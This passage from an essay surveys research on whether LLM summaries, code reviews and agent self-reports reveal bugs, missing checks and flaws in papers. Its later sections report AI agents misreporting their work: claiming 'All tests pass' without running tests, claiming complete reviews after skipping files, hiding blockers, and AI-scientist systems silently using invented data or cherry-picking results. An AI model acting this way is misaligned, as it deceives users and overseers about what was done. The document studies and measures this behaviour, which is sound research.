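Misleading names can also lead a model to describe the wrong behaviour. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave programs names taken from unrelated programs and found that models' answers often followed the names instead of the code. The LLMs they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which misleading cues in code gave human programmers a false first impression.

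Some tools for large codebases are designed to describe what code is for. *CuraLoc* (2026), a system for locating faults, uses the programmer's own description of each function if there is one of at most 400 characters, and a model's summary otherwise. In *Natural Language Summarization Enables Multi-Repository Bug Localization by LLMs in Microservice Architectures*, Rafiei Oskooei, Bozoglan and colleagues (2025) have an LLM describe each file's role in the system instead of its inner workings. This suits their task of finding the file responsible for a bug that someone has already reported. In *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization* (2026), short summaries of this kind were competitive with the full source code for the same task. Such summaries are much less suitable for a reviewer who doesn't yet know that anything is wrong.

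LLMs don't always describe the intention, though. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) has a model fill in a detailed template about a buggy program, and the resulting description "inherits the defect". *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which LLM-written tests tended to expect whatever the code already did, right or wrong. But *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found signs of the opposite tendency. When LLMs wrote tests for programs whose behavior had been changed, over 99% of the tests that failed would have passed on the original program. Whether a description includes a bug may depend on how much detail the task demands and how familiar the code looks.

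### Changing one line and checking the summary

The most direct test of this is by Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. It has four steps:

1. Ask a model to explain a program in plain English.
2. Change one statement, value or condition so that the program behaves differently.
3. Ask the same model, in a new session, to explain the changed program.
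4. Have a person compare the two explanations. If the person can identify the change from them, the model has passed.

Changing a statement means deleting, repeating or moving it. Changing a value might mean replacing a 2 with a 3, and changing a condition might mean replacing "equals" with "does not equal". Khatib and colleagues evaluated 624 summaries of changed programs, based on 62 original programs. The first 324 came from 12 programs that GPT-4 had largely written. For the other 300, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 each summarized 150 changed versions of 50 programs written by people.

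One of the 12 programs stored numbers in a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest number always comes first. Its function `get_min` returned the first item. Khatib and colleagues changed the position from 0 to −1, which in Python means the last item. For the heap [1, 3, 2, 7, 4], the original function returns 1 and the changed one returns 4. GPT-4 explained both versions with the same sentence, "This method returns the smallest element in the heap." That is what the name suggests and what a function with this name normally does. A test could also miss the bug if it used a heap with only one number, because the first item would also be the last.

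GPT-4 did much worse on more complex programs. In this table, a class is a bundle of related data and functions, and threads are parts of a program that run at the same time:

| Program | Changes identifiable from GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multiple threads | 17.3% |

The programs were small, with a median length of 60 lines when GPT-4 passed and 116 when it failed. Neither the kind of change nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference overall. In the compaction experiments, by contrast, inserted instructions survived better near the end.

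The prompt also set no length limit, so GPT-4 had room to mention every change. This suggests that compression isn't the only reason summaries lose flaws. A summarizer can also misread a line, and a longer summary wouldn't correct that.

### Explanations that are too general or wrong

In one of the two kinds of failure that Khatib and colleagues found, the explanation is too general to reveal the change. One program sorted items into groups and had a function that was supposed to return the item at the root of a group. They changed `return i` to `return`, so the function returned nothing when it reached the root. GPT-4 explained that an item that is its own parent is the root, which is true in both versions. It didn't mention what the function returned in its explanation of either version.

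In other cases, the explanation is specific but describes the original program. A hash table, which stores items for quick lookup, usually needs more space once it is about 70% full. One program calculated how full its table was by dividing the number of items by the capacity. After Khatib and colleagues changed the division to multiplication, GPT-4 still described the result as "size divided by capacity". Another program printed customers' wallet balances. The changed version printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 said it printed wallet balances.

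An explanation could leave out the bug in the reading report by being too general or by being wrong. "The code compares September scores with June scores" is true with or without the bug, so the official can't learn about the bug from it. "The code subtracts each pupil's September score from the same pupil's June score" is false. A fact-checker who reads the code carefully could catch the false sentence but would have no reason to object to the general one. Asking for more detail might fix an explanation that is too general, but if the model has misread the line, it will probably produce a more specific mistake.

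### Newer models and larger codebases

GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4 on the same 150 changes to programs written by people:

| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Condition | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

This is a big improvement, but 85.3% probably overstates how often a reviewer would notice the bug. The person scoring could compare explanations of the original and changed programs, whereas a reviewer usually has only the program with the bug. An explanation that `get_min` returns the last item in the heap is correct, but it won't worry a reviewer who doesn't know that the smallest item comes first. GPT-5.2 used words such as "bug" or "incorrect" in just over 48% of the cases it passed, or about 41% of all 150.

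The programs were also mostly short, single functions. Khatib and colleagues call this a best case, and expect GPT-5.2 to do worse on complex programs, though not as badly as GPT-4. Factors other than size matter too, since GPT-4 scored 76.5% on the single functions in the first experiment and only 49.3% on these, possibly because it had largely written the first set itself.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large codebase. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a test of an agent that documents entire software projects. The researchers removed the code of 564 functions from 20 projects and had two small models rewrite each function from its documentation, name and inputs. When the model Qwen3-Coder wrote the documentation, about 46% of the rewritten functions passed their tests on the first attempt, even though an LLM judge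 found that the source code supported about 97% of the documentation's claims. A description can therefore be almost entirely accurate and still lack the information needed to reproduce what the code does. However, the models that rewrote the code probably caused some of the failures, and the experiment didn't test whether documentation reveals bugs.

Asking for a review instead of a summary may help. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), when LLMs correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, though this figure excludes the faulty programs they accepted. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) proposes a prompt that has the model summarize the requirements and the code separately, then compare them. For the reading report, this would mean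 comparing "use the same pupil's June score" with "use the June score from the next row". The comparison only works if the code summary describes what the code actually does, which GPT-4 often failed to do.

### Agents' reports on their own code

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their own code changes were consistently close in meaning to the changed lines, but a one-character bug may barely affect a score of that similarity.

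*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent that a program was failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

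The agent re-examined the routine only after the user objected. The routine received its commands in chunks of SQL, the language programs use to instruct databases. It discarded any chunk that began with a comment, perhaps because it was meant to skip chunks that contained only comments. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine discarded all the commands and never created a table. The agent had added the calls, but its self-report described their purpose and not what happened when they ran. A summarizer that read only the self-report could not have found the bug.

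Another agent also made a real change that didn't have the effect it reported. It raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But each request from the page set the number to 100, so the new default never applied.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 self-reports by coding agents against the logs and other records from before each report. Of these, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, so some of these claims may have been true. The sample came from developers who chose to share their sessions on public projects, and the rate may differ inside companies.

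Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, and 13.3% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check. The claims came from annotations in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers only problems that developers visibly corrected. It therefore leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, which a reviewer should worry about most.

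An agent's report may also reflect its plan more than its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and self-reports from the same public collection of sessions. The self-reports covered about one action in eleven. That isn't necessarily a fault, since few readers want to know about every file an agent opened. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its self-report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading files and running commands, so it can't show whether a report concealed a particular bug.

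The log can help correct a self-report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the reports and the records of the work that preceded them. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught about 60% of them. When they gave it a procedure based on the common kinds of unfaithful claim, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, up from 79%. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share some of the model's mistakes.

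### The gene lists at Duke

The Duke University research that Baggerly and Coombes re-examined contained several hidden errors, and people had to decide which ones mattered. In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues published a method for predicting whether a cancer patient would respond to a drug. They chose laboratory cancer cells that were especially sensitive or resistant to the drug, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours.

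Baggerly, Coombes and Jing Wang reported in *Microarrays*, a 2007 letter, that the published lists of genes were off by one row. For example, one list named probe set (the part of a chip that measures a particular gene) 1881_at instead of 1882_at. They also suspected that someone had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" in the data for the drug doxorubicin. Potti's group counted 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, while the study that supplied the data had 94 and 28.

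Potti (2007) and his colleague Joseph Nevins admitted that the rows had shifted and blamed a software problem. They said the error didn't affect their main results, because the predictions came from the data on the cells and not from the published lists. They also insisted that the labels were accurate.

Baggerly and Coombes seem to have been right about the shift. In their 2009 paper, they examined a later list of genes for the drug cisplatin. The genes on the list did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones, but the genes one row further down did. Running the Duke software on the right cells reproduced the published figure exactly and, after correcting for the shift, 41 of the 45 genes. So the calculation had used different genes from the ones listed. This error would be decisive for a laboratory planning to study the listed genes, but it wouldn't change a patient's prediction.

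The other four genes had a different problem. The researchers had singled them out as evidence that the prediction was biologically plausible, but the software didn't select them, and the chips used in the study didn't measure two of them.

Baggerly and Coombes later found stronger evidence that the labels were reversed. They identified the cells in the doxorubicin data by matching the cells' measurements to public records. One of the supposedly sensitive types had a name that stood for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. The labels for pemetrexed were reversed too, and a trial was using this kind of prediction to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin for patients with lung cancer. The software used 0 and 1 instead of the words "sensitive" and "resistant", so the labels were easy to swap by mistake and the error was hard to see.

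When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the analysis without the errors, the predictions were no better than chance. Correcting the reversed labels would not have rescued the trial, because reversing a chance-level prediction leaves it at chance. If the method had worked, the labels would have been far more decisive than the shifted rows for anyone deciding whether to run the trial, since reversed labels would have directed a drug towards the patients it was least likely to help.

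The reversed labels were still enough to justify stopping the trial, whether or not the method worked. If it worked, the trial might harm patients, and if it didn't, the trial would teach doctors little. The shifted rows mattered mainly as a clue. Baggerly and Coombes already knew that earlier lists were off by one, so they tried the next row for cisplatin, which helped them work out which cells the researchers had used.

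## A control or check that was never done

Baggerly and Coombes could work out what had gone wrong at Duke because the published lists and data contained traces of the errors. Nothing in the reading report showed that a comparison was missing, so the official could read all 600 statements and still not know that ten schools without the programme took the same tests.

When the flaw is a check that was never done, a summary can reveal it only by stating that the check is missing, as in "The report does not compare these pupils with pupils at other schools." This is stated nowhere in the report, so the summarizer has to notice it, which takes some expectation of what the report should contain. The summarizer also has to distinguish this omission from ones that don't matter, such as not measuring the pupils' height or testing their parents.

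The omissions a reader can find depend on where their expectations come from. Anyone who knows how trials work expects a comparison group and could tell from the report alone that this trial had none. But they would need to see the original plan or the data files to learn that the researchers had results from ten other schools and never analysed them. The second discovery is more useful to the official, because the district could then get its comparison without paying for another trial.

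Expecting a check to have been done can also lead a summarizer to report one that wasn't. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from consultations. Two of them included a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, because they had rewritten the patient's history as something the doctor had checked. This may be because medical notes usually include an examination.

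### Finding missing lines

Missing text should be easiest to find when someone supplies the complete version. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 LLMs an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right, and a perfect answer gets 100%. These are some of the results:

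| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |

No model scored above 40% on the code changes. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may have particular trouble noticing a single skipped step.

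Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code changes. On missing lines, they had scored between 30% and 74% for poetry and between 29% and 36% for code. The gap is partly due to the choice of insertions, because a line from a novel stands out in a computer program even without the original for comparison.

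Fu and colleagues suspect the problem lies in attention, the mechanism an LLM uses to relate each part of its input to other parts, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with a short placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since a placeholder also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

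These models are old, and an agent that can run code could solve the test with a file-comparison program. The result matters mainly as a warning about harder cases, where nobody has a complete version to compare against.

### Missing facts in medical notes

Fox and colleagues tested one of those harder cases. An LLM judge reads a consultation transcript and the note based on it, and looks for problems. The note is much shorter than the transcript and uses different words, so the judge can't find omissions by comparing lines and has to notice that a fact is missing.

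The test used pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. Eight versions of the judge assessed each note separately. Counting ties as half, the flawed note did worse than the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%.

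A reviewer has only one note and no matching note to compare it with. None of the eight versions was useful in that situation. The two that classified notes as complete or incomplete flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

Rewording the prompt or asking the judge eight times made little difference. It helped more to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one, so that it looked for specific facts instead of being asked whether anything was missing. One method based on this idea caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Passing even the second check is weak evidence that a note is complete. If 10% of notes had an omission, about 7% of those that passed would still have one.

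These figures may be too harsh. In 143 of the 293 omission pairs, part or all of the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The eight versions also had no reasoning budget. When Fox and colleagues tried two of them with a Gemini model that did reason, one caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the complete ones. However, *One note in three* (2026), which reports the audit of the three scribes, found that neither method's threshold carried over to the scribes' real notes, so a clinic would have to recalibrate either method before relying on it.

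Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Listing the facts works because the transcript contains everything the note should cover. The reading report doesn't list what the researchers should have done, so a judge would need to supply its own list or take one from the researchers' plan.

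### A paper is already a summary

Researchers make plans, write code, try things that fail and collect more data than they use. They compress this work into a paper of a few pages, choosing what to keep. Someone who summarizes the paper is therefore summarizing a summary, and can't recover a check that the paper left out.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this in two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them autonomously. Each system had to build a program that predicts whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data.

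Neither system did that, but both sometimes departed from the instructions by using only part of the supplied data or inventing their own. Agent Laboratory did each in one of its 20 runs. The reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping, and neither paper disclosed the departure. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five of its 20 runs, and its papers sometimes left this out too. It reported scores of 80.3% and 97.5% in two of those runs and 100% in the other three.

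A score of 100% looks excellent to a reader who doesn't know that an honest test could give at most about 80%. Luo and colleagues knew the ceiling, so a high score gave them reason to suspect the work. But Agent Laboratory's run with invented data scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so its score gave no reason for suspicion.

Both systems also try several experiments and choose which to pursue or report. To see how they choose, Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the weakest training results before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, because the winner may have been partly lucky. Readers can't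 detect this if the paper describes only the winner.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
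| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after seeing the test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the fault in question.

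The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. Data leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues put them into existing projects by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs to match but don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, no auditor could have found that fault from the paper alone. Access to the logs and code improved accuracy by 34.5 and 24.5 percentage points for these two faults, but by only 15 and 16.5 for the others. The smaller figures are probably better estimates for faults that arise naturally.

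A newer model would presumably get more out of the logs and code, but it couldn't find evidence in a paper that doesn't contain any. A summarizer couldn't either, even if it wrote a longer summary.

### Files that agents didn't open

Sometimes the person who requests the work specifies what should be checked. If a user asks an agent to review 40 files, anyone with the log can count how many it opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran this check on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs.

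The files for each task fit within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. They planted one to four defects in each task.

By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user and how many of the planted defects they failed to report:

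| What the agent did | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The rate varied from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

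Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the review of proofs, where defects were harder to find. But these agents' users knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest. Users in the misleading runs had no such warning, and those runs account for 58% of all missed defects.

When the agent had seen every line needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it hadn't. So even when it had read all the evidence, it failed to tell the user about one in six defects, either because it didn't recognize the problem or because it left it out.

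Based on these figures, the agent hadn't seen all the evidence in about four fifths of the cases where it missed a defect. Most of the misses therefore happened before the agent wrote its report. A better summary would not have prevented them and could only have told the user which files the agent hadn't read.

Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, which helps explain why those runs still missed about a third of the defects. A user told only that the agent opened all the files might reasonably assume that it read them.

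In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. With delegation, more runs covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent did not disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the problem. But the tasks do resemble the situation where a reviewer most needs an honest report, when there are too many files for the reviewer to read.

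### Brevity and misreporting

In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them. Its self-reports covered only about one in eleven actions, mostly because they were short.

The gaps are still large enough to matter for oversight. When an LLM tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the self-report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The amount a report left out also didn't help identify bad work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, self-reports omitted just 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions, which is too small a difference for a reviewer to notice.

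A summary can harmlessly leave out something that happened if the reader doesn't need it, but misreporting gives the reader a false belief about the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a self-report in which an agent wrote "All tests pass", although it had only read and searched files and had never run a test. In another, the agent said it had created a request to merge some code, but the log contained no such action. Yang and colleagues counted claims of this sort as unfaithful.

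If no tests were run, a claim like "All tests pass" is worse for a reviewer than silence, because the reviewer may not think to ask whether they were run. LLM judges may also accept such claims too readily. A person compared 99 claims with the logs and found no supporting action for 63 of them, but an LLM judge had accepted 37 of those 63. The sample left out claims that simple matching rules could settle, so it can't be used to estimate how often self-reports are wrong in general.

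A summary that doesn't mention a skipped step is harder to classify, because nothing in it is false and the writer may simply have been brief. But readers usually assume that the agent did what they asked, so the omission leaves them believing the step was done. The same omission would be harmless if the agent had done the step, and the reader can't tell from the summary whether it did.

Brevity is also a poor reason not to mention a missing check, which takes only a few words to admit. An agent could write "I didn't open three of the 40 files" in any report long enough to describe its findings. In OverclaimBench, the user had asked about the scope of the review. The official's summary included the length of the reading sessions and the size of the groups, so one of its 30 statements could have been "The report has no comparison group."

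Smyth and colleagues suggest that training might encourage agents to hide gaps. If the people or programs grading an agent's work see only its final message, they may score a report that claims completion higher than one that admits a gap. The researchers didn't test this, but it would explain why agents claimed their reviews were complete when nobody had pressured them to.

The most recent models also sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did this more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so this wasn't part of a general decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception", which suggests that OpenAI considers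 it closer to misreporting than to brevity.

An agent that can't find a file it needs can notice what is missing much more easily than someone summarizing the reading report, because it looked for the file and the log contains the failed attempt. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models often had the information and could have reported it. The same instructions would help much less if a summarizer had only the reading report, which contains no sign that the ten schools exist.

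## Whether a summarizer can keep a flaw it has not recognized

A summary can reveal a flaw that the summarizer never noticed. Suppose the official's summary had included the sentence "The program matched each pupil to the following row." A summarizer could write that just by describing the code, and a statistician who read it would see that the analysis was wrong. The summary would then have *carried* the flaw without *naming* it. To name the flaw, it would need a sentence like "The code uses another pupil's June score, so the link with attendance is unreliable."

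A summarizer can pass on a flaw it has not recognized, but only if it includes the right detail without knowing that the detail matters. This depends on luck or on a habit of keeping details about methods, and the reader has to know enough to see the problem. For a bug, the summarizer must also describe the code accurately, which it can do without recognizing the bug. When Khatib and colleagues made changes to short programs, GPT-5.2's explanations revealed 85% of the changes, although it called only about 41% of them bugs.

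A missing comparison is harder to convey in a summary. The official's summary describes 20 schools that all ran the programme, so an expert might notice that no comparison group is mentioned. But the expert couldn't tell whether the report lacked one or the summary had left it out.

A paper can describe its method in enough detail for readers to find a flaw that its authors missed. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) examines one such paper, on recognizing hand gestures from drones, which reported near-perfect results. The results were probably too good because data from the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. Several LLMs that read only the paper all identified the problem, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

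### Four steps to naming a flaw

To name a flaw, a summarizer has to read the relevant passage, recognize the problem, judge it worth the space and report it. Suppose the chances of success at these steps are 90%, 50%, 80% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much each step could matter:

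| Step made perfect | Chance that the summary names the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reading | 36% |
| Recognizing | 65% |
| Judging it worth the space | 41% |
| Reporting | 36% |

Even if the other three steps were perfect, the chance would be 50%, because the summarizer recognizes only half of the flaws it reads.

A summarizer can make up some of the difference by keeping details that reveal flaws it hasn't recognized. In this example, it reads but doesn't recognize 45% of the flaws. If it keeps 5% of the details that reveal them, and an expert reader understands 60% of the ones it keeps, the reader's chance of learning of the flaw rises from 32% by only about one percentage point. If it keeps half of them, the chance rises to 46%. But keeping half of a report's method details takes far more space than the official's summary had.

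### FLAWS and SPOT

Models did poorly in early tests of recognizing flaws. To build the *FLAWS* benchmark, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine learning papers accepted by a leading conference. They had a model list each paper's main claims, then rewrite one or more passages to undermine a claim while keeping the text coherent. The model threw out errors it considered too easy. It then searched for the remaining errors in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded any it found. This left 713 flawed papers, 448 made with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with GPT-5.

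Five models read these papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages from each, with the most serious first. The table shows how often the planted error was among them:

| Model | First passage | First three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
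| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even when GPT-5 listed the planted error, it put that error first less than a quarter of the time. A summary with room for only one criticism would have left out most of the planted errors GPT-5 had found.

FLAWS understates how well models find errors, because it excludes the errors they found most easily. In the final search, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found about half of the errors that had survived the earlier filters, and FLAWS excluded all the errors they found. But both models knew during that search that the paper contained an error, and a summarizer normally doesn't know this.

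Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used real errors instead. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors from 83 papers, and the papers' own authors had acknowledged every one. Of these, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated figure | 27 |
| Mismatched data | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
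| Mislabelled material | 3 |
| Experimental set-up, such as a missing control | 2 |

Son and colleagues don't count the errors a reader could spot in the abstract, but there are probably very few. Abstracts don't contain figures and rarely contain proofs, which rules out most of the first 64. A mismatch between two numbers would be visible only if the abstract gave both. The remaining nine errors, about 10%, are of kinds that one sentence in an abstract might reveal.

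Flawed papers in general may have a different mix of flaws. Son and colleagues removed many duplicated figures so that they wouldn't dominate the collection. They also excluded errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, and kept only criticisms that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. These rules exclude most bugs and make missing controls less likely to qualify.

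The best model on SPOT, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT counts all the model's other reports as false, even if they are correct. But when experts checked some of these reports by hand, they found only one error that wasn't already known.

Some of the models' criticisms would have misled a reviewer. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn because of a gap in the arguments for two theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticized only Section 3, the one part that the gap didn't affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations. One was for the acid before mixing and the other for the final mixture, but the paper gave the second figure only once and didn't show the calculation. So a detail that appears once can cause a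 false alarm as well as a missed flaw.

### Results from 2026

Newer models recognize many more errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

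Jayaram and colleagues' comparison of these results with o3's 21.1% exaggerates the progress. That figure covers every type of error in SPOT, and o3 did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also marked more generously, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error.

Three studies with planted errors suggest that the best systems now find 70% to 80%:

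- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6%.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 did best and found 71.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best result was 70.6% for astrophysics, from a system that combines several models with calculation tools, and 81.1% for machine learning, from GPT-5.5.

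Different models miss different errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3% of the errors between them, and Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100. But the seven that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test for missing controls, so the high scores in their study are weak evidence of whether models can find a flaw like the missing comparison.

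Natural flaws may also be harder to recognize than planted ones. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound research proposals, but only 1% after the researchers inserted flaws into them. Models were still too uncritical of the subtler, natural flaws in weaker proposals.

All of these systems were looking for problems, and most had plenty of room to report them. A summarizer given an ordinary request and a tight length limit will probably report fewer.

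### Recognized flaws that don't reach the reader

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. About seven of the comments on each paper identified planted errors, and nobody checked how many of the others were correct. The official's summary has 30 statements, so a summarizer with a list like this would have to decide which few problems mattered most.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *Tampered ML*. They took proposals for experiments from published machine learning papers and added one methodological flaw to a copy of each, typically changing only 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version of each pair. They saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

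Models often understood a flaw but failed to give it enough weight. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in both orders only 43% of the time. In the many cases where it was right in just one order, its reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it preferred the flawed version when the order changed. One model called the exclusion of certain failures from a calculation "a red flag" in one order and praised it in the other. Models also excused a flawed procedure because it was common practice, or because the proposal described it openly and in detail. A summarizer that reasons this way might recognize the assumption about missing scores and then drop it because many studies assume the same thing.

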